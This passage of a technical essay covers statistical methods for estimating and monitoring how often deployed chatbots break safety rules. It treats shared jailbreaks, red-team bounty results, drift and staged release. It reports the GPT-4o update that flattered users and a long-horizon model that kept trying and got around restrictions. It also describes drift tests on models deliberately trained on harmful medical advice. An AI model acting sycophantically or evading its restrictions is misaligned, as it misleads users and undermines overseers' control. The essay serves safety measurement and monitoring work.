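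A random sample of 100,000 users would have a 90% chance of including none of the attackers. If it included none, the developer would estimate a rate of about 1 in 10 million, when the true overall rate with 1,000 attempts per attacker is about 1 in 2 million. Sampling messages instead of users would include more of the attackers' activity, but the estimate would still depend on how many attackers there were that week and how hard they tried.

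Public data gives only a rough idea of how common attackers are. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) classified 2.2 million conversations by toxic language. The user used toxic language in 110,229 of them (5%). In a third of those the model did too, which the study counted as a successful jailbreak.

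We can't estimate $h$ or $p_a$ from these counts. A polite request for dangerous instructions would count as normal, and an angry user with no forbidden aim could count as an attacker. The data also mixed ordinary chats with records from hacking events, where people tried to break the models.

### When one success spreads

Attackers can also copy each other. Suppose 1,000 people each make 100 attempts at forbidden requests, with a success rate of 1 in 10,000. Working separately, they would cause 10 violations on average. Now suppose one of them publishes a prompt that works half the time, and 200 people use it for all their attempts. Those 200 people would cause about 10,000 violations, raising the whole group's success rate from 0.01% to about 10% even though the model hasn't changed.

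If the 1,000 people work independently, at least one of them is almost certain to succeed. The number of violations then depends mainly on three things that a test of separate attackers doesn't measure: whether that person shares the prompt, how many people copy it and how soon the developer blocks it.

WildChat, the public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, contains many copied prompts. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that the seven most prominent jailbreaks circulating online appeared 9,845 times in total, from at most 0.6% of the internet addresses in the data. Automatic tools flagged about 52% of the responses to these jailbreaks as toxic, and success rates for individual jailbreaks ranged from 16% to 71%.

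Even so, those responses made up only about 3% of all flagged responses in WildChat. That figure leaves out later responses in the same conversations. The tools flagged 6.6% of all responses in this service, where sexual content was common, so flagged responses had many other sources. A small group of attackers can cause most violations only if ordinary use rarely produces them, as with instructions for weapons.

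Published prompts also affect how developers should test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses paid testers to estimate how much effort a novice would need to get past a model's safeguards. It requires that testers can find a published jailbreak as quickly and easily as a real attacker could, and that they have at least as much access to the model and information about its safeguards as the attacker would. Otherwise, the test could overestimate the effort an attacker needs.

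### The time until a first violation

Instead of asking how often attempts succeed, a developer can ask how many attempts come before the first success. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a patient dies or recovers, provides the tools. The hazard $h(t)$ is the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds if all the earlier ones failed. The chance of no success in the first $t$ attempts is

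$$S(t)=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(s)\bigr)$$

The hazard, which is the chance that an attempt succeeds given that all earlier ones failed, is constant when attempts are independent but can rise when an attacker learns from them. If it starts at 1% and doubles with each attempt, the chance of at least one success within five attempts is 28%, compared with 4.9% if it stays at 1%.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies this approach to conversations of up to eight rounds in which a user presses the model to abandon a correct answer. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses it to estimate how the language of an attack changes the hazard, comparing attempts with the same harmful aim.

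Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict a separate lower limit for each prompt. They define its "time-to-unsafe-sampling", $T$, as the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one. The goal is a limit $L(x)$ such that, for a new prompt drawn at random,

$$P\bigl(T\ge L(x)\bigr)\ge 90\%$$

A limit of 200 for a prompt means that the first unsafe response should come no earlier than the 200th. This limit can be far below the average number of responses it takes to see a failure. If a prompt fails 1 time in 10,000 and its responses are independent, the first failure takes 10,000 responses on average, but the 90% limit is about 1,050.

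The method first trains a predictor on prompts with many sampled responses. For a new prompt $x$, it predicts that a share $\tau$ of first failures will occur before response number $\hat q_\tau(x)$. These predictions may be wrong, so the method checks them on $n$ separate calibration prompts.

Sampling every calibration prompt until it fails would be too expensive. The method instead sets a maximum number of responses for each prompt and decides at random whether to sample up to that maximum or skip the prompt. A prompt with a 1 in 4 chance of selection gets a weight of 4, so that it also represents those skipped. The estimated share of prompts that fail before their predicted limit is

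$$\hat\alpha(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{T_i<\hat q_\tau(x_i)\le C_i\}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight, $C_i$ is the number of responses allowed for prompt $i$, and the last term is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Finally, the method sets $\tau$ to the largest value that keeps the estimated share at or below 10%.

The guarantee holds for any model, even if the predictor is poor or the attempts on one prompt depend on each other, as they would if an attacker learned from each refusal. But its margin of error depends on the budget. With about 20,000 calibration prompts and a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration, the formula guarantees at least 87% coverage if the developer can sample every prompt up to the largest number of attempts allowed. If the average budget is a tenth of that number, it guarantees only 72%.

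The prompts must be independent draws from the same distribution as future ones, and the developer must set each maximum before seeing any responses. New attackers with different prompts would break the first condition. The guarantee also holds on average over all prompts, so if 5% of prompts were jailbreaks, the limits could be too high for every one of them and still be right for 90% of prompts overall.

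Davidov and colleagues tested the method by having Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, complete 99,442 unfinished sentences. They generated about 30 million responses, and a program labelled each as toxic or not. The limits covered close to the intended 90% of prompts at every budget, with little variation between runs. A simpler way of allocating the budget gave unreliable limits at small budgets, and the predictor without calibration was too cautious. The experiments sampled responses repeatedly, without an adaptive attacker, so they don't show how useful the limits would be against one.

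### Limits for a stated group of testers

A developer can also hire people to attack the model and measure how often they succeed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for filters that stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it alone produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The upper limits in the table are calculated as if each discovery were independent of the others.

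| Filter system | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% upper limit per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 29.7 |
| Filter that reads questions and answers together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 27.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 18.5 |

The newer filters' rates are less than half the old one's, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large in the second's favour would still arise by chance about 25% of the time. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests, because testers learn as they go and thousands of queries may belong to one long search. The testers' rewards and the test questions also changed for the third system.

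These rates apply only to the testers in the bounty programme and do not set an upper limit on how often more skilled attackers would succeed. None of the testers found one attack that made the third system answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find such attacks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

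When skilled testers always succeed eventually, the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. But for biological misuse, doing so took 40 times as much expert time for one model as for another released six months earlier. This comparison involves only two models, and another team would need a different amount of time.

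Software testers can estimate what a search has missed with the Good–Turing method, which divides the number of faults seen exactly once by the number of tests. Suppose 10,000 independent attempts reveal 30 kinds of violation, 12 of which appear only once. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. *STADS* (2018) uses this probability to measure the risk that remains after automated testing.

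*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the assurance from testing to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. For a chatbot, the attempts would also have to be independent, so the method suits automated prompts better than a person who learns from each response.

### Does adversarial testing give examples or a rate?

On one view, red-teaming can only produce examples of failures. Testers search for failures instead of sampling them, and a skilled team will find more than an unskilled one in the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use as an "existence proof", which reveals unexpected problems without measuring how common they are. An example can be strong evidence by itself, because if testers can reproduce a dangerous answer, the model is capable of giving it, however many other tests it passes.

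The other position is that a success rate is useful if it refers to a defined attacker and budget. Chouldechova and colleagues require testers to state precisely what counts as success, which harmful aims the test represents and what resources the attacker has. Two rates are comparable only if these match and the tests measure them. In one published set of prompts about political activities, they judged that only one prompt in ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, so a high success rate on that set is weak evidence about safety.

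Kaur adds that when an expert makes 100 attempts, each based on the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial. Five independent campaigns of this length without a success give a 95% upper limit of 45% on the chance that a campaign succeeds. Treating their 500 attempts as independent would give a limit of 0.6%, which is far too optimistic. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 campaign in 20 succeeds would take 59 independent campaigns without a success.

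A few campaigns can still be informative if they succeed much more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so an unsuccessful campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead, an unsuccessful one would be only 1.5 times as likely. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a campaign useful. To measure that rate, a developer needs a model known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never report the result.

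The second position is more convincing for comparing two versions of a model under the same attack, or for deciding whether a safeguard will delay a particular group. But converting a conditional success rate into a violation rate for the released model requires knowing how many attackers there are, how hard they try and how much they copy each other, and a red team can't observe any of these. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic that could supply these figures.

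One small study did compare testing with later use. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 87 educators who built chatbots during a course. Of their 214 chatbots, 36 reached real users, who held 902 conversations with them. For each chatbot, the researchers listed the kinds of request users made and checked whether its builder had tried them.

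The builders had tested 91% of the ordinary kinds of use but only 6 of 23 adversarial ones (26%), such as trying to get the answers to an assignment. Giving away answers made up 38% of the failures with real users, compared with 4% in the builders' tests. In 92% of those cases, the chatbot's instructions already told it not to give direct answers.

Chatbots that were tested more did not fail less often. The study included only 36 chatbots, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and the builders were teachers rather than professional testers. But the result is probably explained by the tests covering few adversarial requests, since extra tests of ordinary requests reveal little about what happens when a student tries to get around the rules.

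## How long does an estimate hold after release?

An estimate made before release describes one model, with one set of instructions and filters, answering one mix of conversations. After release, people may send different prompts, which changes the mix $D(x)$, or the model, instructions or filters may change, which can alter the failure probabilities $p(x)$ for the same prompts. Either kind of change, called drift, can make a correct estimate of the violation rate wrong within weeks.

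### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Effect | What the old test can still provide |
|---|---|---|
| The people who use the model, or their purposes | Alters $D(x)$ | A corrected rate, if the test included the uses that grew |
| How users adapt to the model | Alters $D(x)$, often by adding new kinds of conversation | A partly corrected rate |
| System prompt, tools or safeguards | Alters $p(x)$ | Prompts to run again |
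| The model itself | Alters $p(x)$ | Prompts to run again |

Use can change quickly. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, mostly because existing users changed what they used it for. Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% in July 2025. Total message volume grew almost sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025, so even a constant violation rate would have produced almost six times as many violations a day.

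Users also adapt to what the model does. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 825,000 exchanges from the ChatGPT histories of 300 people. The share of conversations in which a person followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and it increased markedly after the release of GPT-4o. A model that often suggests the next step partly determines the prompts it receives. All participants had at least 100 conversations, so occasional users may have changed less.

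A change to the system can also change how people use it. Requests to create or analyse images and other media grew from 2% of ChatGPT messages to just over 7%, with a jump in April 2025, when OpenAI added new image-generation features.

### Reweighting when one use grows

Suppose one use makes up 1% of traffic and fails 1 time in 1,000, while everything else fails 1 time in a million. The overall violation rate is

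$$0.01\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}+0.99\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1.1\text{ per }100{,}000$$

If the risky use grows to 5% of traffic, the rate rises to about 5.1 per 100,000, even though the model answers every prompt exactly as before.

The developer can correct the old estimate without a new test. If the test contained $n_h$ responses for use $h$, and $k_h$ of them were violations, the reweighted rate is

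$$\hat p_{\text{new}}=\sum_h W'_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

where $W'_h$ is the use's current share of traffic. This is the formula for stratified sampling with new shares in place of the old ones. A test of a million responses under the old mix would contain about 10 violations from the risky use and one from the rest, and reweighting them gives about 5.1 per 100,000.

Measuring the current shares takes little work because the developer only has to sort messages by use. A random sample of 10,000 messages would measure a 5% share with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. But the reweighted rate is still calculated from those 10 old violations, so its relative error is about 32%. A fresh test of a million responses would contain about 51 violations and have a relative error of 14%.

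A change in the mix of uses alone can't raise the overall failure rate by more than the largest factor by which any use's share of messages has grown. Chatterji and colleagues found that the non-work share rose from 53% to 73%, a factor of 1.38. If work and non-work messages had each kept a fixed failure rate, this change could have raised the overall rate by at most 38%. A larger rise would need another explanation, such as a change in the model or in the kinds of message within each group.

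Reweighting an estimate by broad groups can miss important changes within them. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) divides conversations into work, coursework and personal use. In India, Nigeria and Pakistan, the split between work and non-work has been stable since mid-2024, but the share of personal conversations has kept rising. Reweighting by work and non-work would barely change the estimate in those countries, even if personal conversations failed far more often than coursework.

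### Why reweighting cannot cover new uses

If the test contained no examples of a use, $k_h$ and $n_h$ are both zero and the formula can't estimate the use's failure rate. The only certainty is that the use can't add more to the overall rate than its share of traffic. A new use that makes up 0.1% of messages could add anywhere from 0 to 100 violations per 100,000 responses.

A few test examples of a rare use can't rule out a high failure rate. Suppose a use made up 1 in 100,000 messages, so a test of a million messages included 10 from that use, and none led to a violation. The 95% upper limit on the use's failure rate is still 26%. If the use then grows to 1% of traffic, it could add as many as 260 violations per 100,000 responses.

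OpenAI found that forecasts from old public WildChat conversations were worst where current use had moved furthest from them, especially for technical misbehaviour and misbehaviour by agents. Williams and colleagues list other things that can change the mix of conversations, such as world events, connections to other companies' software and the time of year. A change in privacy settings can also alter which conversations a developer is allowed to sample.

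Reweighting the old results doesn't help when the system prompt, a tool, a filter or the model changes, because the failure rate within each kind of use may also change. The developer can instead run the old prompts through the changed system and judge the new responses, as deployment simulation does for a new model. But prompts collected before a feature was added will lack the requests that people make only once it exists.

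### How much do rates vary under one model?

An estimate can become outdated even without a new release. Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly violation rates during one model's deployment with the change from each deployment to the next. For the median category of misbehaviour, the variation within a deployment was larger. Above the 75th percentile, the change between deployments was larger, so a new release is still the most likely cause of a very large change.

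Changes in how the models were used are only one possible reason for the weekly variation. OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during deployment, so the system changed under the same model name. The comparison excluded GPT-5.4 because the available data covered too little of its deployment.

Chance probably added to the variation too. The team's sample of about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations covered almost 14 weeks, or about 14,500 a week if the sampling was even. The rate of self-harm violations was 5.6 per 100,000, so the sample would contain an average of fewer than one a week. With so few violations, the measured weekly rate can double or halve even if the underlying rate stays the same. Leaving out weeks with unusually few conversations, as the team did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

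The variation matters when a developer chooses which past conversations to replay. A long sampling window covers more situations and evens out seasonal patterns. For example, a sample drawn only in August would contain few school assignments. A recent window is closer to what people are asking now, so Williams and colleagues came to suspect that a recent window would have suited their forecasts better.

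A large chatbot can fill either a short or a long window, since it gets far more conversations in a day than anyone will judge. A small service may have to choose between a recent sample and a large one. Suppose it has 100,000 responses a week and a violation rate of 1 in 100,000, rising by 5% a week. The latest week contains one violation on average, which gives a relative error of 100%. Twelve weeks contain about nine, which reduces the error to 33%. Their average rate is 22% below the current one, but the long window is still better. If violations were 100 times as common, the latest week would have an error of only 10%, and the short window would be better.

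### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

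The update had generally done well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

The main fault was that none of the release tests checked for sycophancy. The sample was probably large enough, because a failure that a few testers can sense in ordinary conversation isn't rare. The live comparison used real users, but it measured their approval, through ratings and preferences. People often approve of a response that agrees with them, so a larger comparison would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

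The lack of sycophancy tests became more serious as people's use of ChatGPT changed. OpenAI says that people were asking for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, while its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when user ratings are good.

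### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure that the company found before public release, while staff were testing a model that could work on one task for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around the restriction. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, so the company paused internal access.

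Here the test sample was unrepresentative because OpenAI had designed its tests for models that worked for shorter periods. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unwanted action at each step. A ten-step test would reveal the problem 0.1% of the time, but a 5,000-step task would contain at least one such action 39% of the time. Short tests are even less informative if the chance rises after each obstacle. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so the failure rate per step may not have been constant.

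The judging was also too narrow, because many safeguards checked one action at a time, and a series of actions can break a rule even if each looks acceptable. OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

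That replay is good evidence about known failures, but it can't show how often new ones will occur. OpenAI also reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access, but it did not give the number of tasks, which is needed to calculate an upper limit on the evasion rate.

### Staged release as continued sampling

In a staged release, a developer first gives the model to a small group and expands access only if the results are good. The early users provide a sample of real conversations with it, including the later turns that a replay of old conversations leaves out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a sequence from research in isolated environments to internal use and then public release.

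A larger stage can reveal a failure sooner. At ChatGPT's average of 26 messages per user per week in mid-2025, 10,000 users would receive about 37,000 responses a day. A violation that occurs in 1 in 100,000 responses has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300,000 responses, which these users would receive in about eight days. The table assumes that responses are independent and that a judge examines every one without making mistakes.

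| Users in the first stage | Responses per day | Time for a 95% chance of at least one violation | Time for 100 violations on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,700 | 81 days | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 37,000 | 8 days | 9 months |
| 100,000 | 371,000 | 19 hours | 27 days |
| 1 million | 3.7 million | 2 hours | 3 days |

If the judge examines only one response in ten, each time increases tenfold. A single violation also doesn't prove that the rate is as high as 1 in 100,000, since a much safer model will sometimes produce one.

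Sending only a small share of traffic to a new model limits the harm while the developer investigates. At ChatGPT's published volume, a violation rate of 1 in 100,000 means about 26,000 violations during a 24-hour rollback like the one for GPT-4o. If the new model received only 0.1% of traffic, there would be about 26.

A stage without violations also supports only a limited expansion. By the rule of three, a first stage with no violations is consistent with an average of up to 30 violations in a second stage ten times as large.

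Choosing the early users at random makes their conversations more representative. After the sycophancy update, OpenAI planned to add an "alpha" phase for people who volunteer to give feedback, but volunteers may be more experienced or enthusiastic than most users. Staff are even less typical. Even a random group can miss failures that appear later, because people need time to adapt to a new model and attackers need time to find and share prompts that work. A small group may also include no attackers.

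### Control charts and cumulative sums

After the full release, the developer can keep judging a random sample of responses and watch for a rise in violations. Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced the control chart for this kind of problem in the 1920s. The chart plots each day's count of violations against limits that the count should rarely cross while the process is stable.

Suppose the normal violation rate is 1 in 100,000 and the developer judges a million responses a day. The average daily count is 10 violations, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 19.5, so 20 violations in a day trigger an alarm. If the violation rate doesn't change, a false alarm occurs about once every 290 days.

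A control chart considers each day separately, so it is slow to notice a small, lasting rise. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive days. If $X_t$ is the count on day $t$, one version is

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+X_t-12)$$

The developer starts an investigation when $S_t$ reaches 12. $S_t$ tends to fall back to zero at the normal average of 10 violations a day, but grows by about 3 a day if the average rises to 15. The table gives the average time until an alarm with each method.

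| Violation rate | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (false alarm) | 290 days | About 320 days |
| 30% higher | 23 days | About 10 days |
| 50% higher | 8 days | About 5 days |
| Doubled | 2 days | About 2 days |

These times hold only if the counts are accurate. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the number of false flags would vary by about 32 a day from chance alone, which would hide ten extra violations. People would therefore have to review the flags before plotting the count. Real counts also vary more than they would if violations were independent, because weekends differ from weekdays and one faulty update can affect many responses at once. The developer should therefore set the limits from the variation seen in practice.

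If the developer recalculates the baseline from recent weeks, a slow rise in the count will also raise the alarm limits, and the alarm may never sound. Comparing each day's count with the rate accepted at release avoids this.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

An ordinary significance test repeated every day would soon give a false alarm. Sequential tests, like those used before release, limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

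Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed such a test for changes to the model or the system around it. It gives the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and a judge scores each response from 0 to 1. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the two sets of scores differ. After prompt $t$, the gambler's wealth is

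$$W_t=W_{t-1}\,\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here $b_t$ and $b'_t$ are the scores for the original and current models. The function $\phi$ is a small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts to tell the two sets of scores apart. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ lets the user ignore small changes. If the behaviour hasn't changed by more than the tolerance, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the wealth after every prompt and report a change as soon as it reaches 20.

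Richter and colleagues tried the method on three small models whose safety training they had removed by further training. Using up to 2,000 responses, it detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 5%. But it was detecting changes in the overall toxicity of the responses, which are much easier to detect than a rare violation.

When violations are scored yes or no, prompts on which both models behave well leave the wealth unchanged, or reduce it if there is a tolerance. The method keeps $\phi$ between −1/2 and 1/2, so each new violation less than doubles the wealth, and it takes at least five to reach 20. If an update introduced a violation that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, five would take about 500,000 prompts on average to appear. A graded score could give an earlier warning if responses became slightly worse before they broke the rule.

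Testing the same prompts repeatedly can't detect a change in what users ask. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a sequential method that follows a model's error rate on incoming data and raises an alarm only when the rate rises significantly, so harmless changes in use don't trigger it. Using both tests helps to find the cause of a rise in violations. A change in use is the likely cause if violations become more common in real conversations but not on the fixed prompts, while the system itself has probably changed if they rise on both.

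The fixed test has to use the same settings as the product, because a test run with one setting could miss a change that users of another would see. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes models deliberately trained on varying amounts of subtly harmful medical advice. With reasoning switched off, one model's measured behaviour had shifted by 30 percentage points when 75% of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched on, the change appeared in its answers only when the harmful share reached 90%.

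All these methods count only failures that a judge already looks for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find others, in which a reasoning model checks users' responses for signs that the chatbot did something wrong. A complaint or correction can reveal a failure that nobody had thought to list. This approach is likely to work less well for failures that users like, such as sycophancy, or don't notice.
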